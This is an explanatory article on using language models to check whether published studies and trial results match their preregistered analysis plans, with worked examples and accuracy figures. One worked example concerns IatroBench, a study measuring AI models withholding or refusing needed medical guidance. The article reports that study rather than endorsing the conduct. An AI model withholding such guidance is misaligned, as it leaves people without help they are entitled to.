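# Using language models to check whether reported analyses match the analysis plan

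## Analysis plans, and how rarely anyone checks them

An analysis plan is a document in which researchers state, before they see their data, what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Public registries for the plans of clinical trials opened in 2000, and psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s. Anyone can then compare the plan with the finished paper to see whether the researchers did what they said they would do, but hardly anyone does, mostly because the comparison is slow. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read both documents in minutes, and researchers have begun to build checkers that use them to compare a plan with the report of a study and give a verdict on each point.

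### Why write the plan first

Most datasets allow many defensible analyses. Suppose a psychologist tests whether a sleep app improves mood. She can score mood on either of two questionnaires, measure it at four weeks or eight, keep or drop participants who skipped a night, and adjust for age or not, which makes sixteen possible analyses. If the app does nothing, each analysis still has a 5% chance of crossing the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the sixteen were independent, the chance of at least one crossing it would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. The real figure is lower because the analyses all use the same people, but it is still well above 5%.

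Psychologists call this latitude "researcher degrees of freedom". Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Comparing dream to reality* that seeing the data can influence the choice of analysis even when nobody is trying to get a particular result. If the psychologist files a dated plan that she can no longer edit, she commits herself to one of the sixteen analyses, and her false-positive rate returns to 5%. She can still run the other fifteen, but readers will know that she chose them later.

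Researchers should sometimes depart from their analysis plan, for example when recruitment falls short, a statistical model does not fit, or a reviewer proposes a better test. A departure from the plan is called a deviation. It may well improve the study, and readers can judge it for themselves if the researchers report it. An undisclosed deviation is worrying because readers assume that the analysis was the planned one. "Discrepancy" is a broader term for any mismatch between two documents, including one caused by a typing error or an outdated registry entry.

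### The documents themselves

Fields have different names for analysis plans, and the documents vary in how much they specify. Suppose investigators are planning a trial of a blood-pressure drug. Before enrolling anyone, they file a *trial registration*, a short structured entry in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Under "primary outcome", the main result the trial is designed to measure, they enter "change in systolic blood pressure at 12 weeks". They also write a *protocol*, the full manual for running the trial, which an ethics committee reads. It specifies that a nurse takes three seated readings and averages the last two. In the *statistical analysis plan*, the trial's statistician specifies a linear regression of the 12-week reading on treatment, adjusted for the starting reading and the clinic, and a method for filling in missing values.

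Psychologists usually write a *preregistration* and post it on a public repository such as the Open Science Framework. In one preregistration quoted by Claesen and colleagues, the researchers committed to recruiting children until 80 had passed a check that the experimental manipulation had worked on them. Economists and political scientists call theirs a *pre-analysis plan*. For example, a team studying cash grants to farmers might name household food spending as its main outcome and promise separate estimates for women and men.

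A *reporting checklist* is a different sort of document. It lists what every paper of a given type should contain and includes nothing specific to a particular study. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). Under item 6a, a paper should completely define the planned outcomes, and under item 6b, it should report any changes to them after the trial began, with reasons. An author can therefore switch outcomes and still comply with CONSORT if the paper reports the switch and the reason for it.

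One study may have several of these documents, and they need not agree. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) found earlier comparisons of papers with registrations, ethics applications, grant applications and applications for marketing approval. Often no one had marked any of these documents as the binding version. Registries also let investigators amend an entry, so a checker has to know which version stood when the trial began. Some registrations come too late to count as plans. *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies* (Cristea, Naudet and colleagues) covers a random sample of 130 trials published in journals in 2024. Investigators had registered only 69 of them in advance, even with 30 days' grace. The median delay for late registrations was 632 days.

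### How often papers depart from their plans

The TARG review is the broadest count. It pools 89 articles that each compared a batch of papers with their plans, covering roughly 7,000 studies in total, nearly all of them clinical. Between 29% and 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and between 50% and 75% had at least one in a secondary outcome. Those ranges are confidence intervals for an average, and results varied widely between articles. The prediction interval for what the next such article would find on primary outcomes is 10% to 68%. Fewer people have looked beyond outcomes. An estimated 19% to 52% of studies had a discrepancy in the statistical analysis, based on twelve articles, and an estimated 26% to 44% had one in sample size.

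There is less evidence on how often authors disclose these discrepancies. The TARG reviewers could find no count of studies whose authors had disclosed the change in 57 of the 89 articles. From 21 articles that allowed an estimate, they concluded that authors disclose an outcome discrepancy in 4% to 19% of the studies that have one. The headline percentages include both disclosed and undisclosed discrepancies, but if disclosure is that rare, excluding the disclosed ones would not lower the percentages much.

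It is harder to say whether researchers change outcomes in order to get significant results. In the TARG data, 49% to 66% of the outcome discrepancies favoured statistical significance, but that range is hard to interpret without knowing what share would do so by accident. Studies with a discrepancy were, if anything, slightly less likely than the others to contain a significant result, although only seven articles provide evidence on this. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reports that in as many as half of the trials, nobody could determine whether the change favoured significance.

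The rate of primary outcome discrepancies does not seem to have fallen. Jones and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of trials and found that a median of 31% of trials had one. A decade later, Cristea and colleagues found discrepancies in 24 of their 69 properly registered trials, or 35%. Nelson and colleagues, in the programme of the Peer Review Congress (2025), reported a lower figure, classing 18.5% of published primary outcomes as discordant with the registry. However, they counted outcomes rather than trials, and a trial with several primary outcomes has several chances of a discrepancy.

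*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) is the best source for a close look at individual trials. The team examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each outcome with the protocol or, if they could find no suitable protocol, with the registry entry from before the trial began. They counted an outcome as correctly reported if the trialists had declared the change. Even so, the trialists had correctly reported only 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They had also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, an average of more than five per trial. They had declared 13.7% of all the new outcomes as new.

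By this standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction. That is far above the TARG figures, partly because one undeclared secondary outcome was enough to count. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials. All five journals had publicly endorsed CONSORT. Their editors published 23 of the letters, and those at the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received.

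There is less data on psychology, but its record is no better. Claesen and colleagues collected the articles that *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The articles had 38 plans, but 11 were too hard to find or had too little detail to check. Two raters compared the other 27 with the papers on six points, including hypotheses, sample size, exclusion criteria and analysis, and gave the authors the benefit of any reasonable doubt. Two studies followed the plan throughout, and a third disclosed every deviation. The remaining 24 each had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding participants (12).

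Some of these deviations are tiny. The researchers who had planned for 80 children recruited one extra by mistake and reported this in the paper. If they hadn't reported it, their study would have been counted among the 24. The count is therefore a better measure of how openly researchers report deviations than of how much harm the deviations do.

Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view with a much larger sample in *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology*. They compared 300 preregistrations with the corresponding papers and found frequent undisclosed deviations, chiefly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria. In their figures in the Peer Review Congress programme, many papers were classed as neither consistent nor inconsistent with the plan. For the statistical model, 135 papers were consistent, 44 were inconsistent and 121 were neither.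 For the data collection procedure, 176 were neither. Inconsistency was most common in the inference criteria (the rule for what will count as support for a hypothesis, such as a significance threshold), with 196 papers inconsistent, though the journal abstract does not single out this element. The team also found that preregistrations often lack methodological detail, which can make deviations impossible to show.

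*Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 non-preregistered studies on related subjects. If preregistration kept researchers from hunting for significance, the preregistered studies should have had fewer significant results and smaller effects. The team detected no difference in either, though the preregistered studies had larger samples (960 participants on average against 537). Matching is weaker than random assignment, and both measures are indirect, but the result is about what one would expect if researchers assume that no one will read their plans.

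### Who looks

Editors and reviewers probably seldom check a manuscript against its preregistration. Syed (2025), in *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations*, read the review histories of 201 articles on preregistered studies in the PLOS journals, which publish the peer reviews of many of their articles. At least one editor or reviewer mentioned the preregistration in 43% of the articles, someone opened it in 14%, and someone commented on how it related to the manuscript in 10%. Of the 689 individual editors and reviewers, 18% mentioned the preregistration, 5% reported opening it and 3% discussed how it compared with the manuscript. Some reviewers may have opened a plan, found nothing wrong and written nothing about it, so the true rate of looking is probably somewhat higher.

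Medical reviewers report doing better. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* (Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud, 2013) surveyed trial authors and reviewers for medical journals. Of the 676 respondents who had reviewed a trial in the previous two years, 232 (34.3%) had examined the registry entry. Excluding the 58 who gave no usable answer raises that to 38%. Only 37.5% of those invited took part, and people who care about registries were presumably more willing to answer. Among respondents who had not looked, a third said the manuscript had no registration number, a third said they lacked time, and a quarter thought the registered information was of no use to a reviewer.

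The respondents also disagreed about who should check that the manuscript matches the registration, with 31% choosing the academic editor, 26% the managing editor and 25% the peer reviewer. Giving peer reviewers the registration details may not reduce discrepancies either. The TARG group describes a later trial in which researchers did this and it had no effect.

Much of the reason plans are so rarely checked is the work involved. Each trial took the COMPare team between one and seven hours to assess, with a second researcher verifying the work and a senior clinician then repeating it. Few unpaid reviewers will spend that much time. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), who built the checker described in *RegCheck*, suggest that the work involved may also be one reason papers don't report departures from their plans, since authors who never reread their plan may not know that they departed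 from it.

### Language models and embeddings

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers train it further to follow instructions, so a user can give it a registration and a paper and ask whether the sample sizes match. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the answer can be wrong even when it is fluent.

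Many checkers also use text embeddings to find the relevant passages. An embedding model converts a passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can split a long paper into chunks, embed each one, and retrieve those most similar to a phrase such as "exclusion criteria" for the language model to judge. This is useful because authors change their wording between plan and paper. Claesen and colleagues found "racial prejudice" in a plan and "racial bias" in the paper, which a search for the exact phrase would miss. People miss these changes too. The COMPare team learned of two errors in its own coding, both involving outcomes that the trialists had reported under a different name.

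### Scoring a checker

Researchers evaluate a checker by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, item by item. An item is a single commitment that someone can check on its own. Suppose experts checked 200 items and found real discrepancies in 40, a base rate of 20%. The counts below are invented.

| | Real discrepancy | No discrepancy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags the item | 30 | 20 | 50 |
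| Checker does not flag it | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real discrepancies that the checker flags (30 of 40, or 75%). Precision is the share of its flags that are right (30 of 50, or 60%). Specificity is the share of consistent items that it correctly leaves unflagged (140 of 160, or 87.5%). An editor worried about missing discrepancies will care most about recall, while an author who has to answer every flag will care about precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Here it is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

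The checker and the experts agree on 170 of 200 items, or 85%, but this overstates how well the checker performs, because one that never flagged anything would score 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The checker flags 25% of items and the experts flag 20%, so by chance both would flag 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of items and both would pass 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, for a total of 65%. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. The checker that never flags anything gets zero. Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between people. For example, two TARG reviewers reached 0.67 when deciding which of 464 abstracts belonged in their review.

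Precision also depends on the base rate of discrepancies. If the same checker reviews 800 items containing the same 40 discrepancies, with its recall and specificity unchanged, it still finds 30 of the 40 but raises 95 false alarms among the 760 consistent items. Its precision drops from 60% to 24%.

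## Turning a plan into items that can be checked

Asking a checker whether a paper followed its plan tends to produce a vague answer, because a paper can follow most of the plan and depart from it in a few places. Someone first has to choose which version of the plan counts, split it into items, define each item and decide what verdicts are possible. People should do most of this themselves, even when a language model will give the verdicts. In RegCheck, for example, Cummins and colleagues leave it to the user to define what the software compares.

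### Choosing the version that counts

The plan used for checking is usually the last version that the researchers filed before they could see the data. Some repositories make this version easy to find. At PsychArchives, a psychology repository, researchers who want to change their plan before data access submit a new protocol with a short description of the changes. According to *Update your preregistration*, the repository typically gives the new version its own timestamp and keeps the old one on record. Authors report later departures from the plan as deviations when they submit the manuscript. Papers also go through versions, so it helps to record which one the checker read.

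It also helps to confirm that the checker received the plan. Scienceverse, which develops the manuscript-checking software metacheck, posted a demonstration in which the language model Llama 3.3 70B compares sample sizes with preregistrations. In the posted output, the field for the planned sample size contains only "NA", but the model's response still states that a study of lemurs did not deviate in the number of species or tasks. The response then adds that the sample size cannot be judged without the plan.

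### Items and definitions

Each item needs a single answer, so "We will exclude participants who fail two attention checks and log-transform reaction times" is two items. Some commitments, such as a rule against using pilot data, apply to every analysis but may appear pages away from the hypotheses. Whoever splits the plan should attach these commitments to each analysis, or the checker will probably miss them.

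Each item then needs a definition precise enough that two people would look for the same thing. For sample size, it should specify whether the number refers to people or observations, and whether to count them before or after exclusions. The *Demo Output Preview* of another checker, PrereGPT, shows why. The preregistration gives 21,060 participants and reserves 10% of them for developing the analysis code. The paper reports 21,060 observations in the sample it analysed and 23,413 people overall, and it does not mention the reserved 10%. PrereGPT put all this into one paragraph about possible deviations, but at least two items there need different verdicts, one about what the number 21,060 counts and one about the reserved data.

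A definition could also allow a margin, so that small shortfalls pass. In the lemur study, the researchers planned to test ten mongoose lemurs but tested nine. Scienceverse treats this as a deviation that the authors should discuss, although it hardly affects the test. That seems better than allowing a margin, which would put a judgement about importance into a definition that few readers will see.

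### Five verdicts

The psychologist with the sleep app may or may not have planned to measure mood at four weeks. Anything a checker could find fits one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The report describes what the plan specified | Planned four weeks, reported four weeks |
| Disclosed deviation | They differ, and the authors identify the change | Reported eight weeks, "instead of the planned four" |
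| Undisclosed deviation | They differ, and the authors do not identify the change | Reported eight weeks without comment |
| Plan silent | The plan leaves the point open | No time point in the plan |
| Report silent | The plan settles the point, but readers cannot tell what the researchers did | Planned four weeks, reported "at follow-up" |

Omissions from the report and omissions from the plan need separate verdicts rather than a shared verdict of "unclear", because an author can still add a missing detail to the report but can't prespecify it once the data are in. A review of randomised trials, *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses*, makes a similar distinction between changes and additions. In 12 trials (13%), the investigators had changed the set of patients analysed by adding exclusions without explanation. In another 8 (9%), the original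 plan had not mentioned which patients to analyse, and in 7 (8%) it had given incomplete detail.

Authors often describe what they did without mentioning that they had planned something else. Under the verdicts used here, that is an undisclosed deviation.

### A worked example

*IatroBench* tests whether AI models withhold medical guidance from people who need it. Its author, the physician David Gringras, put 60 clinical scenarios to six models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then used a protocol he had written to score each response for "omission harm", from 0 (the user has a workable way forward) to 4 (total refusal). His first hypothesis was that omission harm is widespread.

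An April 2026 copy of Gringras's paper has a table that lists each registered test beside the test he ran. For the first hypothesis, the registered test is a "per-model one-sided Wilcoxon, median OH > 0.5", with a Holm–Bonferroni correction across six models and α = 0.05. This means he planned to test whether each model's typical omission harm (OH) exceeds 0.5, using a 5% threshold made stricter because there are six tests. The table lists the test he ran as "Identical" and the deviations as "None".

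A later revision gives a different account. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, explains that the registration called for an analysis at the level of scenarios and excluded empty outputs, meaning responses with no text. He had analysed individual responses and counted the empty ones at the maximum score of 4. He had also used scores from a pilot run, though the registration excluded pilot data. Splitting the plan into items gives this:

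| Item | Registered | As run | Verdict, April copy | Verdict, later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | One-sided Wilcoxon for each model | Same | Match | Match |
| Threshold | Median above 0.5 | Same | Match | Match |
| Correction | Holm, across six models | Same | Match | Match |
| Significance level | 0.05 | Same | Match | Match |
| Unit of analysis | Scenario | Individual response | Undisclosed deviation | Disclosed deviation |
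| Empty outputs | Excluded | Scored as 4 | Undisclosed deviation | Disclosed deviation |
| Pilot data | Excluded | 540 of 785 scores | Undisclosed deviation | Disclosed deviation |

The last three items do not appear in the test as quoted in the April table. A checker that relied on the author's summary of his plan would have reported four matches and stopped.

The disclosure changes the conclusion for one of the six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the analysis as run, all six pass, and GPT-5.2 has the weakest result, with a p-value of about 0.00003. Gringras reports that under the registered rule the other five pass and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08). GPT-5.2's average omission harm is 1.13 with its 18 empty outputs and 0.64 without them. Its 125 scores also come from only 53 scenarios, so the original test treated repeated answers to the same question as independent evidence. GPT-5.2's pass therefore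 depends on choices that Gringras had not planned, which readers of the April copy could not have learned from its table.

Even the rerun is probably not the full registered analysis. Gringras mentions correcting the unit of analysis and the empty outputs, but the Opus scores he used for 18 of the 60 scenarios come only from the pilot run. For the other 42, he had one scored response per model, so each "scenario-level" score comes from a single response.

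Another row of the April table has the same weakness. It covers the hypothesis that models would do little active harm, for which the registered criterion was an upper confidence limit of at most 0.5 on a separate scale. It reports no deviation and lists four of six models as passing. In the later revision, only three models meet the criterion. The fourth, DeepSeek, has an average of 0.48 but an upper limit of 0.58.

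Describing how an analysis was done should not count as disclosing that it departed from the plan. One version of the paper has a note under a table explaining that GPT-5.2's average includes filtered responses scored as 4. Readers could not tell from this note that anything had changed until the later revision added that the registration excluded such outputs.

### Vague and conditional plans

Some plans are too vague to violate. If a psychologist writes "we will exclude outliers", any exclusion rule is consistent with the plan. The right verdict is "plan silent" rather than "match", because she never committed to a specific rule. Comparing the plan with the paper can show what she left open and, if she reports it, which rule she used, but not whether she tried other rules first or left the plan vague on purpose.

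Registrations often contain too little detail for a study to deviate from them, a point for which Cummins and colleagues cite Hahn and colleagues (2025), among others. Van den Akker and colleagues measured a closely related property they call producibility, which is how well someone could conduct the study from the information in the preregistration. More comprehensive templates typically led to more producible plans. Researchers also specified the measurement of their variables better than other parts of the study.

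Data Colada, a blog about research methods in behavioural science, objects that these ratings ignore context. The raters did not count details that a preregistration supplied by referring to another paper, even when the study was a replication of that paper. But psychologists use such papers and the conventions of their field to interpret plans. Nearly every published test in behavioural science is two-sided with a 5% threshold, so a plan that omits these details arguably leaves little choice in how to run the test.

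The objection seems right about cited papers. A method section published years earlier is as fixed as the plan, so the checker should read it as part of the plan. Conventions are riskier, because after reading the paper being checked, it is easy to decide that whatever the authors did was conventional. Before anyone opens that paper, the definitions should list the conventions that may fill a gap in the plan.

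A conditional plan needs to be split into a trigger and an action. Willroth and Atherton (2024) preregistered a good example for a survey of journal editors: they would collect responses for one week and, if they had fewer than 100, send a reminder and wait three more days. They report sending the reminder, waiting three days and closing the survey. Only 44 editors consented to take part in total, so they must have had fewer than 100 responses after one week. Both the trigger and the action match the plan, and a reader can confirm this without seeing the data.

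"If the data are skewed, we will log-transform them" is much weaker. The action is clear, but the plan does not specify how skewed the data must be. If the paper reports a log-transformed analysis, the action is consistent with the plan and the verdict on the threshold is plan silent. If it reports an untransformed analysis and gives no measure of skew, the verdict on the trigger is report silent, because the data may not have been skewed. Measuring the skew would require the data, and even then the researchers would have chosen the cut-off after seeing them.

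*IatroBench* has a conditional item that was harder to check than it looked. Gringras had registered that he would revise the scoring prompt if agreement between a physician's scores and Claude Opus's, measured by kappa, fell below 0.60. In the April copy, he reported a kappa of 0.375 and disclosed that he had kept the prompt, arguing that tuning it until it passed would fit it to those 100 responses. A checker would reasonably have called this a disclosed deviation. In the later revision, he attributes the same kappa to a different scorer, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and reports that Opus scores exist for only 7 of the 100 responses, so the trigger had never been properly tested. Comparing the registration with the April copy could not have revealed this, because the error was in the paper's account of its own data.

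### Amendments and early stopping

Suppose the investigators in the blood-pressure trial move their primary outcome from 12 weeks to 24. They file the amendment before unblinding, when they learn which patients received the drug. The published paper matches the amended plan but not the original. A checker can usefully compare the paper with both plans, but the headline verdict should come from the amended one, because investigators who do not know who received the drug cannot easily choose an outcome that favours it. In COMPare, Goldacre and colleagues were stricter and used plans from before the trial began.

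If the report gives the date of unblinding, the documents can show what changed and when, but not what the investigators knew. Side effects may have revealed which patients were taking the drug, or someone may have looked at results for the two groups combined. In an open-label trial, where everyone knows the treatments from the start, the amendment date is much less reassuring.

Early stopping raises a similar question about what researchers had seen. If a psychologist tests her results at the halfway point and again at the end, with a 5% threshold each time, her false-positive rate rises to about 8%. A plan can allow for this with stricter thresholds, and stopping under such a rule matches the plan. Stopping short of the planned number of participants without such a rule is a deviation, even if the researchers disclose it. The documents show how many participants there were and what reason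 the researchers gave for stopping, but not whether anyone had looked at the results before deciding to stop.

One of Scienceverse's examples is a study of emotional memory with two cohorts. The researchers wanted 60 people in each and reached that number in the first, but stopped at 56 in the second when the pandemic closed their laboratory on 13 March 2020. Llama classified the shortfall as a deviation from the preregistration. According to the paper, however, the researchers had not preregistered the second cohort, so the correct verdict is "plan silent". If they had, this would have been a disclosed deviation with an unusually believable reason, since the pandemic did not depend on the results.

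### Analyses added later

A checker that only works through the plan item by item will miss any analysis the plan does not contain, so it must also list each analysis in the report and look for it in the plan. An added analysis gets the verdict "plan silent", with a note on whether the authors labelled it exploratory. *Preregistration*, an online guide for authors, recommends reporting every planned analysis whatever its result and putting added ones in a separate, well-marked section.

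*It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, describes what can happen without the label. The abstract of a psychology paper about pledges called its study "pre-registered". A preregistration existed, but the paper's statistical evidence did not come from it, and the paper did not disclose this. The bloggers could work this out because both documents were public.

A label used in one part of a paper can also be missing from another. In one version of *IatroBench*, Gringras describes a follow-up with new kinds of user, such as a lawyer, as "exploratory" in the body of the paper, but the abstract presents its result as an established explanation of why models withhold information. In the later revision, he concludes that the follow-up cannot identify the cause. The checker should look for the label wherever the result appears, especially in the abstract.

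Rubin (2025) points out that neither statistical theory nor the philosophy of science has an agreed formal definition of the difference between confirmatory and exploratory analyses. A model can avoid most of that dispute by checking only whether an analysis was in the plan and whether the paper discloses this. It still cannot discover how many other analyses the researchers ran but did not report.

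### When a deviation is justified

The five verdicts don't indicate whether a deviation was a good idea. Lakens's *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) proposes judging a deviation by its effect on the severity of the test and the validity of the inference. A test is severe if it would probably have counted against the claim had the claim been false. The concept of severity comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo.

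A deviation from the plan can make a test more or less severe. If the psychologist switches mood questionnaires because the second one gave a significant result, a useless app can pass more easily, so the test is less severe. But suppose she planned an ordinary t-test, and her two groups turn out to differ in both size and spread. The ordinary t-test can then produce false positives far more than 5% of the time. Switching to a version that allows for unequal spread brings the rate back to about 5%, which makes her test more severe.

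Lakens discusses five circumstances in which researchers may need to deviate from their plan: unforeseen events, errors in the preregistration, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the falsification of auxiliary hypotheses. An auxiliary hypothesis is something the test takes for granted, such as that participants understood the questionnaire. None of these circumstances justifies a deviation by itself. The mongoose lemur dropping out was an unforeseen event with little effect on severity, but researchers could also use an unforeseen event as an excuse to stop while the results look good.

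*IatroBench* deviates from its plan by treating repeated responses to one scenario as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is and so lowers severity. A second deviation, counting empty outputs, is easier to defend because a blank answer gives a patient no help. But GPT-5.2's blanks may have come from the study's own limit on response length, in which case they are weak evidence of what the model withholds. The rerun reverses both choices at once, so it cannot show which of them accounts for GPT-5.2's pass.

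Readers can only make such judgements if authors report deviations in a usable form. Willroth and Atherton's template is a table with one row for each deviation, in which authors select its type and the reason for it. After feedback from editors, they added a section for "unregistered steps", where authors list decisions that the plan had left ambiguous. The rows correspond closely to disclosed deviations and the added section to "plan silent" items, so a completed table is useful input for a checker. The checker should still compare the table with the plan, because the April table in *IatroBench* left out many deviations.

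A survey of editors suggests that filling in such a table won't count against authors. Willroth and Atherton asked the 34 editors in their final sample how deviations would affect their view of a manuscript, on a scale from 1 (significantly negative) to 5 (significantly positive). Deviations that authors reported and explained averaged 3.3, slightly better than neutral, while those that came to light only during peer review averaged 1.3. The gap is large, although the sample is small, from 170 editors invited, and those who answered may be unusually sympathetic to open science.

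## Comparing trial registrations with posted results

A checker can most easily compare two versions of the same registry entry. On ClinicalTrials.gov, investigators list each outcome as primary, secondary or other, with a title, description and time frame. After the trial, they post results for each outcome in the same entry, and the registry keeps the earlier versions. Software can therefore download the plan and the report in nearly the same format, without searching a long paper for the outcomes.

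Reading old versions of a registry entry can also uncover changes that comparing the paper with only the current entry would miss. For *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) read the registry histories and papers of 292 trials at German university medical centres. In 41 of them (14%), the latest entry matched the paper, but the investigators had changed a primary outcome in the registry after the trial began.

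### The elements of an outcome

To compare two outcomes, a checker needs to know what an outcome consists of. *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an outcome into six elements: domain (a broad concept such as pain or depression), specific measurement, specific metric, cutoff, variable type and time point. EQUATOR Network's *14. Outcomes*, which explains the relevant item in CONSORT 2025, uses an older scheme that has a single "method of aggregation" in place of cutoff and variable type.

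Much the same team built and tested a checker based on these elements, described in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026). They dropped the domain because ClinicalTrials.gov does not request it and they could not infer it reliably. They added priority, meaning whether an outcome is primary, secondary or other. Priority describes an outcome's importance rather than how to calculate it, but demoting a disappointing primary outcome is an obvious way to mislead readers.

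The blood-pressure trial described earlier had "change in systolic blood pressure at 12 weeks" as its primary outcome. Each row below shows one way the posted results could differ from that registration.

| Element | What it specifies | At registration | In the posted results | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Primary, secondary or other | Primary | Secondary | Priority change |
| Specific measurement | The scale, test or event | Systolic blood pressure | Diastolic blood pressure | Change in definition |
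| Specific metric | The value taken from each patient | Change from the start to week 12 | Value at week 12 | Change in definition |
| Cutoff | Any threshold applied to that value | Not applicable | Below 120 mm Hg | Change in definition |
| Variable type | Continuous or categorical | Not reported | Continuous | More complete |
| Time point | When the values are recorded | 12 weeks | 24 weeks | Change in definition |

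Some elements of an outcome's definition change together. Adding a cutoff, such as 120, usually also makes the variable categorical, because each patient's reading becomes a yes or a no.

The variable type in this example is "not reported" because the registration does not specify whether the investigators will average the changes or count the patients whose blood pressure fell by a certain amount. Adding the word "mean" would have made this clear. Small gaps like this leave room for many different results. In an example from Ying and colleagues' guidance, up to 27 different results would be consistent with an outcome registered as the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, at weeks 0, 4, 8 and 12.

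For each element, the checker returns "no change", "more complete", "less complete" or "change in definition". These correspond roughly to the five verdicts introduced earlier. "More complete" means that the report defines an element that the plan left undefined, and "less complete" means the reverse. A "change in definition" is a deviation, which may or may not be disclosed. "No change" covers elements that match, including those with typing corrections or rewordings such as "day 7" for "week 1". It also covers elements that neither version defines, so an outcome that is badly specified in both can pass as unchanged.

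### From registry entry to verdict

The software first downloads two versions of the entry: the last one before the trial's start date and the most recent one, which contains the results. It then defines the elements in each version, matches the outcomes across versions and compares the matched pairs.

Eight prompts cover the definitions. Three are for the specific measurement, which was the hardest element to define, partly because some outcomes combine several events or scales. The metric and the variable type have two prompts each, one for each version of the entry, because the posted results contain extra fields that help identify them. The cutoff has one prompt. The prompts are very long, some over 10,000 words, and include worked examples of experts reasoning to an answer. The model must write out its own reasoning before it answers.

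One of the trials compared two drugs for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis that affects the spine. Its entry listed "no radiographic progression" at week 104 on a named X-ray score as an outcome. OpenAI's o1 model identified the score as the specific measurement but gave "not reported" for the cutoff, because the entry didn't specify how small a change in the score counts as no progression. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, classed the variable as categorical because the description mentions a proportion of patients.

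Another prompt has the model match registered outcomes to posted ones. Along with the text, the model receives two similarity scores, which ordinary code calculates from the words the two descriptions share. Each registered outcome can have only one match. The software labels registered outcomes without a match "missing" and posted outcomes without one "added". If investigators split a composite outcome, such as "heart attack or stroke", into its parts, one part counts as the match and the other as added.

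The last three prompts compare the specific measurement, the cutoff and the time point. Priority, metric and variable type take their values from fixed lists, so at this stage ordinary code, rather than a model, checks whether the two strings are identical. The time point is the only element the model compares without defining it first. Ying and colleagues found that direct comparison worked better for the time point and worse for everything else.

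GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini each answer every question except the matching question, which GPT-4o handles alone. The software keeps any answer that at least two models give, and picks one at random if all three disagree. This vote did slightly better than any single model, and the models differed little. Accuracy fell when the team removed the long examples from the prompts, so the prompts may have mattered more than the choice of model.

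The team later changed its plan. Ying, Vorland and colleagues (2024) originally proposed, in *GPT's Performance in Identifying Outcome Changes on ClinicalTrials.gov*, to test only GPT-4, with a scheme that still included the domain and the method of aggregation. The planned test set of 150 trials stayed the same.

### How well it worked

The team developed the prompts on 225 trials with 3,424 outcomes, revising them after each batch until further changes brought no notable improvement. They then tested the checker on 150 new trials, all of them completed and randomised, with posted results. A third fell under US reporting law, a third had funding from the National Institutes of Health, and a third fit neither category.

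The test set had 2,292 outcomes, 1,032 from the registrations and 1,260 from the latest entries. This total counts each matched outcome twice, so 1,463 were distinct. Two people rated each trial independently, but both saw GPT-4o's answers beside the registry text, which may have biased them towards agreeing with the model.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Match an outcome with its partner | 821 of 829 (99.0%) |
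| Identify a missing outcome | 195 of 203 (96.1%) |
| Identify an added outcome | 422 of 431 (97.9%) |
| Detect a change of priority | Recall 100%, specificity 99.2% |
| Detect any change in a matched outcome | Recall 0.97, precision 0.95 |
| Detect an incomplete definition at registration | Recall 0.91, precision 0.98 |
| Detect an incomplete definition in the latest entry | Recall 0.67, specificity 0.94 |

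The matching result is the most impressive, because investigators reorder and reword their outcomes and every later step depends on pairing them correctly. The priority result is the least impressive, because priority is just the heading under which the investigators entered the outcome. Precision for detecting any change was 0.95, but flagging every pair would have scored 0.84, since 689 of the 821 correctly matched pairs had changed.

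Performance on the separate elements was a little lower. The checker's agreement with the human raters on how elements were defined at registration ranged from 86.5% for the specific measurement to 95.6% for the cutoff. When classifying the type of change, it agreed with them on 88.1% to 97.2% of pairs, depending on the element. The two humans agreed with each other on 80.2% to 96.2%, so the checker matched their final answers about as often as they had matched each other.

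The checker missed a larger share of the less serious changes. Its recall was 0.99 for outcomes in which the definition of some element had changed and 0.95 for outcomes that had changed only in completeness. For the specific measurement, metric and cutoff, between 5% and 7% of the pairs that the checker passed as unchanged had changed. An editor could accept that rate for a first check, but perhaps not for a trial that will decide whether a drug reaches the market.

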